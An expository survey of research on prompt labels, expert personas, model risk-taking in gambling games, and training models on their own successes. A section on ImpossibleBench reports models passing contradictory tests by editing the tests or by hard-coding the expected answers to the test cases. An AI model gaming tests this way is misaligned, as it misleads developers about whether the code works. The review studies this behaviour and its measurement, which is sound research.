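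Labels on each sentence or line worked much better than labels on whole documents. This suggests that claims of success in prompts may work less well, since prompts usually make the claim only once, at the top. The amount of labelled text also mattered. A model trained with labels throughout produced 1.3 personal details per thousand characters, while one trained with them only in the second half produced 1.8.

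The rest of the prompt can also counteract a label. In another test, a second model wrote prompts designed to draw out offensive text, personal details or untidy code, and improved them over ten rounds. The models with "good" labels stayed much safer than ordinary ones on the first two tasks, but their scores worsened with each round. An insulting prompt is evidence that more insults will follow, even when the label is "good". Korbak and colleagues point out that a model given poor code is likewise likely to continue with more of it, even if the user wants something better. The quality of the text in a prompt can therefore condition the model's output even without a label.

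### Labels for programs that passed their tests

In *LETI*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) used labels closer to the claim "this code passes its tests". They had a model write 128 programs for each of 374 short Python problems and ran every program against its problem's tests. They then trained the model on these programs, with "good" in front of those that passed and "bad" in front of those that failed, along with any error message from Python. In later rounds, they prompted the model with "good" and trained it on the new programs it wrote.

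The larger of their two models, with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), solved 4.5% of new problems from the same collection at first and 28.0% after six rounds. Most of this gain came from cleaner output, because the original model tended to keep writing after it had finished the program, which caused syntax errors. When the researchers cut off the extra text automatically, the six rounds raised the success rate only from 26.9% to 29.5%.

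They then compared the labels on several kinds of task:

- On problems from the training collection, "good" generally did better than "bad", and both did better than no label.
- On HumanEval, there was very little difference between "good" and "bad", and both did clearly worse than no label.
- On school mathematics and general reasoning, the choice of label usually made little difference. "Good" beat "bad" only when the model solved the mathematics by writing short programs, some of which looked very like the programs it had trained on.

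The comparison between "good" and "bad" labels is the most useful one for premise 1. A label in a prompt both makes a claim about quality and indicates the kind of text that follows. If both labels help equally, or both do harm equally, the claim about quality isn't responsible. Wang and colleagues attribute the HumanEval result to the kind of text. In their account, training had tied both labels to programs like those in the training collection, while the model's wider knowledge of programming remained tied to text without labels.

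A label can therefore work as an outcome condition on familiar tasks but stop doing so on unfamiliar ones. However, the training set was very narrow. Korbak and colleagues labelled nearly 2 million documents for their toxicity experiment, and a success label applied to that much varied text might transfer to new tasks more easily.

### Source and quality tags

Developers used tags to steer language models before these experiments. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes for properties such as their source. Users could choose a kind of text by starting a prompt with its code. The paper also describes work from 2024 that attached quality ratings to text during post-training. Asking those models for highly rated text produced text that people liked better, as premise 1 predicts when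 a model has learned that the ratings are reliable.

More recent research has also used tags to make pretraining more efficient. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with detailed tags before each document matched the performance of ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion. A document's web address and a fine-grained quality score each helped, but combining them did not help further. Coarse tags made no noticeable difference.

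This is consistent with the results for two simple labels, because *Beyond URLs* measures how quickly a model learns, while Korbak and colleagues measured how its output changes when it is prompted with the label "good". A model may learn little about language from a label with two values and still be steered well by it.

Training with tags can also make a model worse at interpreting ordinary prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained with and without tags on artificial languages generated by formal rules. The models trained with tags were less accurate at inferring hidden properties of the text from a short prompt, but about as accurate from a longer one. They may have had less practice at this inference because they could get the properties from the tags. Prompting with a short claim such as "an expert wrote this"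 relies on the same kind of inference, because the claim is not one of the tags from training.

### A comment that announced correct code

Claims in ordinary words have produced much less consistent results. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) tested one such claim on StarCoder, an open model for writing code. Before every HumanEval problem, they put the file name "solutions/solution_1.py" and the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". The model's success rate rose from 33.6% to 40.8%.

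The same lines had a negligible effect on StarCoderBase, the version of that model before its final training on Python. A third model, CodeGen-16B-Mono, dropped from 29.3% to 28.1%. Li and colleagues left out the file name for CodeGen because the model had no marker for one, and they note that other wording might have helped.

The word "correct" may not have caused StarCoder's gain. The researchers tried a few prefixes on the benchmark itself and reported one that worked, so some of the gain may be due to luck. The run with the prefix also used a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and lowering it can change the success rate by itself.

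The researchers were also trying to solve a particular problem. StarCoder sometimes gave what was in effect an empty answer, such as a comment telling the reader to insert code. Suppose that the prefix stopped all the empty answers and left the quality of the others unchanged. It would then account for the entire gain if the share of empty answers had been

1 − (33.6 ÷ 40.8) = 18%

Li and colleagues mention "several cases" of empty answers without giving a share, so this remains a guess.

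Even on this explanation, the prefix would work as a condition. Online programming exercises often leave a gap for the student to fill, so an empty answer is a reasonable prediction of how such a page continues. A file of solutions is unlikely to contain a gap. The prefix would then help by changing the type of document the model predicts. The labels in the experiment by Wang and colleagues also changed the type of document on HumanEval, but here the change improved the result. A comment in the same file announcing an incorrect implementation would have been a good test of whether the claim of correctness mattered.

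### Assistants told that they are experts

Researchers have tested claims of expertise on assistants more often than any other claim. The early evidence was poor. *Principled Personas* reviews 21 papers that gave models a persona (a described identity) to improve their work. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, often without saying which version, and some papers didn't test the models without a persona for comparison.

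The paper's own experiments cover nine open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from 27 tasks in subjects such as law, physics and algebra, first without a persona and then with various kinds of persona. Some expert personas were fixed for the whole task, such as "an expert in biology". A language model wrote others to suit each question, at one of three levels of specificity: broad ("history"), focused ("ancient history") or niche ("Minoan civilization").

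Accuracy improved or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of persona. On most of these tasks, it showed no significant change.

| Model and persona | Tasks helped | No significant change | Tasks harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, focused expert | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, niche expert | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Across all the models and tasks, the focused and niche experts produced significant gains on average, but the broad and fixed experts did not. The narrower personas may have helped because they can contain a hint, rather than because they claim skill. For example, one niche persona was an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which indicates what kind of mathematics the question needs and would also help a person taking an exam.

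The gains from greater expertise were small. Each step from broad to focused to niche added 0.8 percentage points, and each step from an unrelated field to a related field to the right one added 0.2. The researchers also tried six levels of education, from "uneducated" to a graduate degree. Each step up added 0.7 points, for a total of about 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest.

These small gains could mean that assistants already write like experts. Suppose that an assistant with no persona predicts a competent author 90% of the time and an incompetent one 10% of the time. If competent authors are right 80% of the time and the others 30%, its accuracy is

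(0.9 × 80%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 75%

Even if the model conditioned on it perfectly, a claim of expertise could then raise accuracy by only 5 points, to 80%, while a claim of ignorance would lower it by 45 points, to 30%. The actual difference between "uneducated" and "graduate" was much smaller. The biggest Llama and Gemma models tended to follow the order of the education levels, in 51% to 88% of comparisons, but the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly didn't. On average, assistants seem to keep most of their knowledge even when the prompt describes someone who would lack it. Post-training may be one reason, since it can reward right answers regardless of the persona in the prompt.

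Irrelevant details sometimes affected accuracy more than claims of skill did. When the researchers told models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, accuracy changed significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. The change was usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. These figures overstate the typical harm because they use the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. Still, names and colours lowered accuracy on average. If "your favorite color is green" can change a model's accuracy in mathematics, a change after "you are an expert" is weak evidence that the model understood a claim about skill.

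Instructions to ignore irrelevant details, or to revise an answer first written without a persona, helped only the two largest models. They tended to make the expert personas less useful for smaller models.

### Better manners and worse recall

In a later paper, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a clearer pattern. They distinguished between tasks that depend on facts learned in pretraining and tasks that depend on tone, format or caution. They wrote twelve personas, eight for experts in areas such as coding and mathematics and four for general behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor.

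On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona puts the model into a mode for following instructions, which interferes with its recall of facts. In one of their examples, a model without a persona correctly calculated a 35/36 probability that two dice would total at least 3. With a mathematics expert persona, it added 3 and 6 and got nine outcomes with a total below 3.

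The results for open-ended questions were mixed. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the ratings by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. One writing task was to ask a supervisor for feedback on a report. The persona added a subject line, a polite greeting and a numbered list of questions, and the rating rose from 7 to 9. The persona improved the presentation, which is a large part of what such ratings measure.

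The next table compares three conditions on five models. The "average persona" is the mean result over all twelve personas, and the "matched persona" is the one that suits the task. The last three columns give the share of harmful requests that each model refused, averaged over three tests.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, average persona | MMLU, matched persona | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, average persona | Refusals, matched persona |
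|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 60.3% | 59.4% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 53.1% | 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On MMLU, the matched expert persona lowered these models' accuracy by 9.4 points on average, and the average persona lowered it by 9.3, so claiming relevant expertise made almost no difference compared with other personas. Any persona lowered accuracy, even one unrelated to the question.

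Some of the damage may come from how the model answered rather than from lost knowledge. With the matched expert, Llama-3.1-8B's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% that random guessing would give on four-option questions. Lost knowledge alone would not bring the score below chance. More likely, the persona led the model to write replies that the scoring program misread, or to favour one option regardless of the question.

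The persona's content did affect refusals. The first three models refused more harmful requests with the matched persona than with the average one, by 2 to 9 points. A safety monitor persona describes how to behave, and these assistants had learned in post-training to adjust their behaviour to such descriptions. But claiming expertise in chemistry in the prompt can't give a model knowledge it lacks.

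The two R1 models rarely refused. Their developers had retrained them on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Hu and colleagues think this erased the models' earlier safety training. Almost any persona raised these two models' ratings for reasoning, coding and science. An expert persona helped little or no more than an unrelated one, so the researchers attribute the gains to the longer prompt.

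Hu and colleagues used these findings to build PRISM, an add-on that learns when persona-style answers are better than plain ones. In one model, PRISM was active on about 6% of MMLU questions but on 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. The model kept its MMLU score and refused more harmful requests. All the models in the table are small by current standards, and the researchers did not test whether the effects are as large in larger models.

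### Tests from later in 2026

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much larger benefits from expert roles in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, using prompts that told the model it was an expert, such as a mathematician or physician, and asked it to think step by step in that role. The largest gain was 44 percentage points.

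The table gives results for four of the models on algebra problems with five answer options (AQuA-RAT), school mathematics with numerical answers (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science questions (OpenBookQA). In each cell, the first figure is the better result from two prompts without a role, and the second is the result with a role from the researchers' list.

| Model | AQuA-RAT | GSM8K | OpenBookQA |
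|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3% → 82.7% | 87.0% → 85.8% | 87.2% → 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.4% → 80.3% | 89.1% → 88.5% | 96.6% → 95.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.1% → 74.0% | 87.7% → 90.0% | 73.2% → 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.2% → 67.3% | 86.2% → 87.4% | 85.4% → 51.4% |

Gemma made the 44-point gain on AQuA-RAT. Without a role, it scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, although it solved 86% of the problems in GSM8K. A model this good at arithmetic is unlikely to have known almost no algebra until it was called an expert. A program extracted the answers by searching each reply for a letter or number in the expected form, so a prompt that changes the layout of a reply can change the score without changing the reasoning. Gemma's results on OpenBookQA also suggest that layout affected the scores, since adding "Let's think step by step" to the plain prompt cut its score from 85.4% to 32.8%.

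The effects were much smaller on GSM8K, where the answer is a number. The role changed these four models' accuracy by −1.2 to +2.3 points.

The choice of roles probably also inflated the results. Khan and colleagues tried all eight roles on GPT-4o-mini and used the most effective one for the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When researchers choose the best of several prompts on a benchmark and report its score on the same questions, some of its advantage is luck. This selection is a small case of survivorship bias in the research itself. Khan and colleagues also found that unconventional roles lowered performance, which suggests that the role should suit the task but doesn't show that claiming skill has an effect of its own.

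Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, avoided some of these problems. They gave every model the same questions, used the same program to read all the answers, and asked again if a reply was unreadable. Eight models that had not been asked to reason answered questions from ten multiple-choice collections. Asking them to think step by step raised accuracy by 4.41 points over asking for the answer alone, and asking them to do so "as a reliability engineer" raised it by 4.25 points. The role added nothing to the effect of reasoning, but many of the questions covered medicine or mathematics, in which a reliability engineer has no special expertise. A role matched to each subject might have done better.

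Preet and colleagues also tested four models that reason by default before they answer. The expert role and the step-by-step instruction each changed these models' accuracy by no more than about half a point, which was not statistically significant. They did not try roles on the more powerful commercial models in their study, such as GPT-5.4, because they could not keep those models' settings constant. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, about three times the largest effect any prompt had on the first eight models.

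Other research suggests that prompts matter less as models improve. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) cites one study in which personas had no significant effect in most cases across six models, and another, from 2026, in which newer GPT models gained less than older ones from structured prompts for writing code and sometimes did worse with them. The large effects reported in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current assistants, at least for questions with a right answer.

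### Why fixed answers can't reveal a taste for luck

The evidence for premise 1 is strongest for labels that developers attached to training text and weakest for claims of expertise made to assistants. The experiments do not settle how prompts affect decisions that involve chance, because nearly all of them used questions with fixed answers, repeatable tests or scores for the text itself.

A multiple-choice question has one option that is always right, so no option resembles the gamble in the one-move game, which has a rare big win and a low average. A guess can be lucky on a single question, but the luck averages out over thousands. If a claim of success made a model gamble more, its score on GSM8K could stay the same. Likewise, the drop in accuracy that Hu and colleagues found on MMLU is not evidence that personas lead to gambling.

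Selective reporting has little effect here either. The result of seven times eight doesn't depend on luck, so there are no unlucky attempts missing from the training text.

Average accuracy could hide the behaviour that matters most for the argument. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, personas consistently affected caution, and their content mattered there, but relevant expertise did not consistently improve recall. Advice about money or a career depends on caution as well as on facts. An assistant might recall the same facts about shares whether the prompt describes "a prudent accountant" or "an investor who made a fortune", but recommend different investments. To detect this, researchers have to offer models a choice between two options, where the one with the bigger possible win has the worse average outcome.

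## Tests where chance decides the outcome

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a claim of success makes a model choose strategies that depend on luck, so the evidence comes from experiments on related questions. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, offered language models bets that lose money on average and varied the prompt's instructions about the model's goal. None of these instructions included a claim that anyone had already won.

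### Games that lose money on average

In the investment game, a model starts with $100. In each round it can stop and keep its money, or put some of it into one of three gambles. Two of the six models chose from this menu:

| Option | Chance of a payout | Payout per dollar | Average result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | $1.00 | No change |
| Low risk | 50% | $1.80 | Lose 10 cents |
| Medium risk | 25% | $3.60 | Lose 10 cents |
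| High risk | 10% | $9.00 | Lose 10 cents |

The other four models had a similar menu, in which the safest and riskiest gambles again lost the same amount on average. A model that maximized its average return would stop at once, and choosing one of these two gambles over the other reflects only a preference about risk.

Each prompt contained an instruction for the model to set its own target amount and base its decisions on it, an instruction to maximise its reward, both, or neither. Without a target, the models went bankrupt in about 19% of games, whether or not they were told to maximise their reward. With a target, they went bankrupt in about 36% and chose the riskiest gamble 38% to 42% of the time, compared with 26% to 32% without one. Models with a target also raised it during play in at least a quarter of games.

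The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate rose from 16% to 50%, while Gemma-2-9B's stayed at 11%. Some of the figures for the riskiest gamble are unreliable, because many replies from the two GPT models were cut off before they stated a decision, and the scoring program counted the last option mentioned as the decision. Among the GPT replies that stated a decision, the target instruction still raised the riskiest gamble's share from 5.5% to 19.6%.

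Lee and colleagues' other main game was a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its stakes than when every stake was fixed at $10. A follow-up with LLaMA-3.1-8B traced most of this increase to decisions made after a loss. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed stake of $70, in 5% when it chose one stake at the start, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. Its average stake was smallest when it could keep choosing, but it played about 16 rounds instead of one or two. A high bankruptcy rate can therefore result from continuing to bet, even if the model doesn't especially favor rare big wins. The choice among the three investments is better evidence of whether it does.

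### Following an instruction or predicting a winner

The target instruction could have raised risk-taking simply because the models obeyed it. A player who stops at once keeps $100, so anyone with a target of $200 has to gamble. Since every gamble loses money on average, the player's expected final balance can't exceed $100, and

chance of reaching $200 ≤ $100 ÷ $200 = 50%

Even the best strategy for reaching this target fails at least half the time. The riskiest gamble may be a good choice, because a $13 stake can win more than the $100 still needed.

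Return conditioning predicts the same behaviour. In a record of these games, everyone who reached $200 must have gambled, so a model that conditioned on reaching $200 would gamble too. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, although obedience is the simpler one for assistants trained to follow instructions.

The instruction to maximise reward does slightly better at separating obedience from imitation of winners. The best way to obey it is to stop immediately, but a model that treated it like a Decision Transformer's highest target score would imitate the biggest winners and gamble more. In the investment game, this instruction left the bankruptcy rate almost unchanged. In the slot machine game, it raised the two open models' bets by about 6% of their balance, compared with 5% for the target instruction. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of claims of success,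 since "maximise your reward" doesn't state that anyone received a large one.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, one example of a winning gambler was usually not enough to make language models gamble more. The prompt included an example game in which the player either bet cautiously or raised the stakes and won a larger bet. Three commercial models were each tested with fixed stakes and with stakes the model chose, and the bolder example made a clear difference in only one of these six comparisons. It raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's bankruptcy rate from 21% to 52% when the model chose its stakes. The model may have responded partly to a false profit, because both examples overstated the player's balance after a win, and the bolder one overstated it by more. The two open models went bankrupt about equally often with either example.

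In another version of the slot machine game, telling the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best had a larger effect. When the models could choose their stakes, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this version, with or without this information. Giving only the odds and the payout helped less. Prompts that gave both had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of added instructions. A user who worries about lucky strategies may therefore do better to state the expected return than to rely on the model to calculate it.

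Other experiments show that models adopt an attitude to risk when a prompt assigns one. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) gave three models a questionnaire for investors, in which a higher score meant a greater appetite for risk. The average score was about 10 when the prompt described a risk-averse person, about 20 for a risk-neutral person and in the high 30s for a risk-seeking one. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models acted as sellers who set the lowest price they would accept at an auction. A higher minimum can bring in more money but makes it more likely that nothing sells. The models raised the minimum when told to seek risk but kept it close to its usual level when told to avoid risk, which suggests that they were cautious by default.

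These prompts state the desired attitude directly. A prompt such as "She made a fortune" would affect risk-taking only if the model inferred from her wealth that she had probably taken risks. The experiments show that models can act on a stated attitude, but not whether they make that inference.

A model may also overvalue gambles when the prompt makes no claim about success. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites research in which models, like people, gave small probabilities too much weight when a prompt described them and too little when the models learned from repeated outcomes. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), models that learned from rewards judged each reward partly by comparison with the alternatives on offer. An option can then look good because the alternatives were poor. Counting risky choices alone would mix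 these biases with the effect of the prompt, so any test of success claims needs to present the same choice with and without the claim.

### Whether models absorb the optimism of the record

Selective reporting can influence a model's choices only if the model learns the biased frequencies in its training text. Several papers argue that models do learn them, but they mostly measure something else.

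Kong and colleagues measured how often research papers on financial language models discuss five kinds of bias, including survivorship bias. They also surveyed people in the field, and 74% of the 50 who finished the survey said tools for checking these biases were scarce or non-existent. Both results concern researchers' habits. As evidence that the models themselves are biased, Kong and colleagues cite work by others in which models favoured the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicted, and were more confident about larger firms. Survivorship in the training text could explain this, but so could the greater amount of news about large companies. A preference for large, established companies would also tend to make investment advice safer, whereas the worry about prompting for success is that it makes advice riskier.

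Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, makes a similar argument about systems that automate scientific research. The paper defines a "null result gap" as

share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan takes these shares to be 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan then multiplies three factors, one each for searching the literature, summarising it and reviewing the results automatically, and concludes that a system doing all three could amplify the bias about 2.2 times. The factors, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, are first-order estimates that Chauhan based on related research, not on measurements of a working system.

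In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Sungmin Lee (2026) proposes two experiments on this bias but reports no results for either. In the first, which would measure the bias, models would be given the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, without the results, and would estimate each trial's probability of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate the failed trials' chances. A fairer check would compare the average forecast with the share of all the trials that succeeded, because any imperfect forecaster will be too hopeful about some failures. The second experiment would add summaries of related trials to the prompt, and Lee predicts that summaries of only the successful ones would make the forecasts worse.

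In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the 469 real effects but were systematically too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes replications with the same pattern, including simulations that produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

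Publication bias in the training text might cause this exaggeration, since journals prefer large, clear effects. But simulated participants also differ less from one another than real people do, as *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* found in its auctions. If a message persuades almost every simulated reader but only some real ones, the simulated effect will be too large even if the training text is unbiased.

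Recent models do much better when asked for a forecast instead of a performance. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and scored the forecasts against results released after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome measured, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

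The forecasts were only slightly exaggerated. For three recent models, when one forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher than another, the reported effect was on average 0.086 to 0.090 higher. This makes a large bias towards positive results unlikely. However, Vivalt could score a forecast only if the study's results had become public. If null results were never made public, expecting too few of them would not lower a model's score.

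Models made the opposite error in a biology test. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a hypothesis, such as a claim that a drug lowers the activity of a gene, with results from related experiments, and asked them to estimate the probability that the hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their probabilities were generally too low, and overall they did no better than if they had always answered 50%.

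The researchers had selected the hypotheses so that half were true, whereas the original datasets were unbalanced. A low estimate might be reasonable for a hypothesis drawn from those datasets and wrong only for this test. When the prompt told the models to start from 50%, their probabilities became somewhat more accurate. Still, a model that had simply learned to expect experiments to succeed would be unlikely to estimate too low. Igoe and colleagues also found that models changed their estimates too much in response to new evidence. This could matter when luck affects results, because a single good result justifies only a small change.

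Together, these comparisons give little support to the idea that current models predict success everywhere. They can't settle premise 2, which requires a bias that favours risky strategies over safe ones, because none of the researchers compared forecasts for strategies that differ in how much they depend on chance.

### Judging a decision by its result

A model could also favour lucky strategies when a user asks it to evaluate a plan that has already worked. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that 95% of patients survive, but this patient dies. The recommendation was as good as if the patient had lived. To test a model for outcome bias, an experimenter could describe the decision and the odds in identical words, change only the outcome, and ask the model to rate the decision. Apparently, no one has published a test of this kind on language models.

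The nearest research is about how models explain success and failure. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three models short descriptions, such as a student winning a mathematics competition, and four possible causes. They scored the answers as

score = P(effort) + P(ability) − P(difficulty of the task) − P(luck)

For a success, "difficulty" here means that the task was easy. A model that gives the four causes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores 0.4, meaning it mostly credits the person. The models tended to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to difficulty or luck, but the smallest of the three, Aya-Expanse-8B, mostly chose difficulty and luck for both outcomes.

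A model that credits success to ability might also approve of a gambler's judgement after a win. But the scores can't show whether a model gave luck too little credit, because the descriptions don't say how much luck was involved, and ability probably explains most victories in mathematics competitions. The answers also varied with the person's apparent sex, race, religion and nationality, which were the main subject of the research.

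### Programs that pass faulty tests

Weak software tests add another kind of chance, since a wrong program passes if the tests happen to miss its mistake. Unlike a lucky bet, which could lose if repeated, the program will keep passing until someone writes different tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) covers an extreme case. It alters the tests for two collections of programming problems so that they contradict the written task, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. A program that follows the task then fails, so every program that passes is wrong. The prompts tell the models to follow the task when it conflicts with the tests.

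GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks that involved repairing real software after one expected answer in the tests was changed to a wrong one. It passed 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote programs that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference on impossible puzzles, whose tests contradicted each other. Adding "and pass all tests" to a prompt that asked for a program following the specification had little visible effect. GPT-5 and an earlier OpenAI model, o3, passed more than 85% of the puzzles with or without those words, although rates this high left little room for an increase. A stricter prompt, which told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, reduced GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

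The choice of prompt made no significant difference to scores on the original puzzles, so a developer who compared prompts only by those scores would have missed a change from over 85% to 1% in how often GPT-5 produced a program that passed by breaking the specification.

Repeated attempts also helped wrong programs pass. When models could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed, their average success on the original repair tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while their pass rate on tasks made impossible by contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on the impossible tasks almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

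These figures show that the share of wrong programs that pass depends not only on the tests but also on whether the model can see them, how many times it can try, and whether the prompt gives it an acceptable way to stop. They don't measure how often code that passes ordinary tests is wrong, because Zhong and colleagues made these tests faulty on purpose.

### An experiment that would test the claim directly

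A direct test needs text for which the experimenter knows each strategy's true success rate and how often people report each result. Real text doesn't come with these numbers, so the experimenter would have to create the text. The experimenter could invent several hundred trades, each with a steady strategy that works 60% of the time and a gamble that works 10% of the time, as in the earlier example. Randomly assigning made-up names to the strategies would prevent the model from relying on its earlier training.

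For each trade, a computer would simulate 1,000 people using each strategy and write short accounts of what happened to them. The experimenter would then train identical models on three versions of this text that differ only in which accounts they include. The earlier formula for selective reporting predicts how often each model should choose the gamble.

| Accounts included | Steady strategy, wins and losses | Gamble, wins and losses | Gamble's share, result omitted | Gamble's share, success claimed |
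|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 and 400 | 100 and 900 | 50% | 14.3% |
| Wins only | 600 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Mostly surprising results | 60 and 400 | 100 and 45 | 24.0% | 62.5% |

In the last version, people report every gambling win but only one gambling loss in twenty, and every steady loss but only one steady win in ten. If a model conditioned exactly on success, claiming success in the prompt would lower the true success rate of its recommendations from 48% to 29%.

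The three versions also distinguish conditioning on the claim "it worked" from obeying it as an instruction. If the model conditions on the claim, adding it should make the model choose the gamble less often with complete records, equally often with wins only, and more often with mostly surprising results. If the model treats the claim as an instruction to seek big gains, it should choose the gamble more often in all three versions. A model that ignores the claim would make the same choices with and without it.

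The experimenter should also try the words "it failed". The gamble's predicted share is then 69% if the records are complete and 10% if they contain mostly surprising results. If "it failed" and "it worked" had the same effect, the model would be responding to the presence of an extra sentence rather than to its meaning, as happened with the "good" and "bad" labels on unfamiliar programming problems.

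The tests should also check whether word order matters. People usually describe what they did before how it turned out, but an outcome-conditioned prompt gives the result first. A model might learn how often each strategy works from accounts in the usual order, yet fail to use that knowledge when the result comes first. To test this, accounts for half of the trades could begin with the result. Another set could give the gamble much larger payouts, to compare "it worked" with "it made her rich".

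The experimenter could easily measure the choices by reading the probability of each strategy's name from the model. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The experimenter could then post-train the same models as assistants and ask them for advice. If the base models matched the predicted shares and the assistants didn't, post-training would be the likely reason.

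Simulated accounts are much more uniform than real writing, so a model might learn their frequencies unusually well. Scattering them thinly through ordinary text would make the test more realistic. Even a clear result would show only how models respond to a known reporting bias, not how large that bias is in real text. Measuring its size requires a field with a list of every attempt, such as clinical trials that researchers had to register in advance. An experimenter could count the written accounts of each registered trial, use the counts to predict the shares, and check whether a claim of success moves a model's treatment recommendations in the predicted direction.

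## Training a model on its own successes

A base model can learn which strategies work only from what people have written about them. During post-training, developers often grade the model's own attempts at tasks, which can add another source of evidence. A grading program records failures as reliably as successes, so selective reporting has less influence on what the model learns from these attempts.

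### How the loop works

In its simplest form, this training repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts each task many times.
2. A program or a person grades the attempts and throws away the failures.
3. Developers train the model to predict the attempts that remain, then return to step 1 with the new model.

The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a version called STaR, which keeps the worked solutions that succeeded and trains the model on them. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo notes that such filtering is now a core part of post-training, and that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used it to stabilise their reinforcement learning.

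Each round applies success conditioning to the model's own attempts instead of to human writing. A strategy's share of the training examples still depends on f × p × w, as in the earlier formula for accounts of success. But every success now enters the data exactly once, however lucky it was, so w is 1 for every strategy. Discarded failures still lower a strategy's share, because they use up attempts without adding examples.

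Suppose a model has learned from the invented text in the last section, where people mostly report surprising results. It recommends the gamble 24% of the time when the prompt omits the result. The steady strategy actually succeeds six times as often, so each round of training on the model's successes divides the odds that it recommends the gamble by six. The gamble's share falls to 5% after one round and 0.9% after two. A strategy that once won by luck would keep its share only if it went on winning as often as the steady one.

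### A proof that the loop finds the best policy

For a single decision, Douglas and colleagues derive the general rule:

share after k rounds ∝ starting share × (success rate)^k

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". As k grows, the share of the strategy with the highest success rate approaches 100%, however rare it was at first. The rule is part of a proof that repeated success conditioning converges on an optimal policy in tasks with any fixed number of steps. In longer tasks, the later choices converge first, and the share of each opening move then rises or falls according to its success rate when followed by good play. In the three-diamond game, for example, the share of games that open with a diamond drops from a half to a third in the first round, then rises to a half, two-thirds and four-fifths over the next three.

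The proof assumes finitely many steps, situations and actions, and an environment whose probabilities stay the same. Success must be either achieved or not, and depend only on the final situation and action. The proof also assumes that each round conditions exactly on success, which would require unlimited attempts and perfect training. Finally, the starting policy must give every action some probability, because an action that starts at zero stays at zero however well it would have worked.

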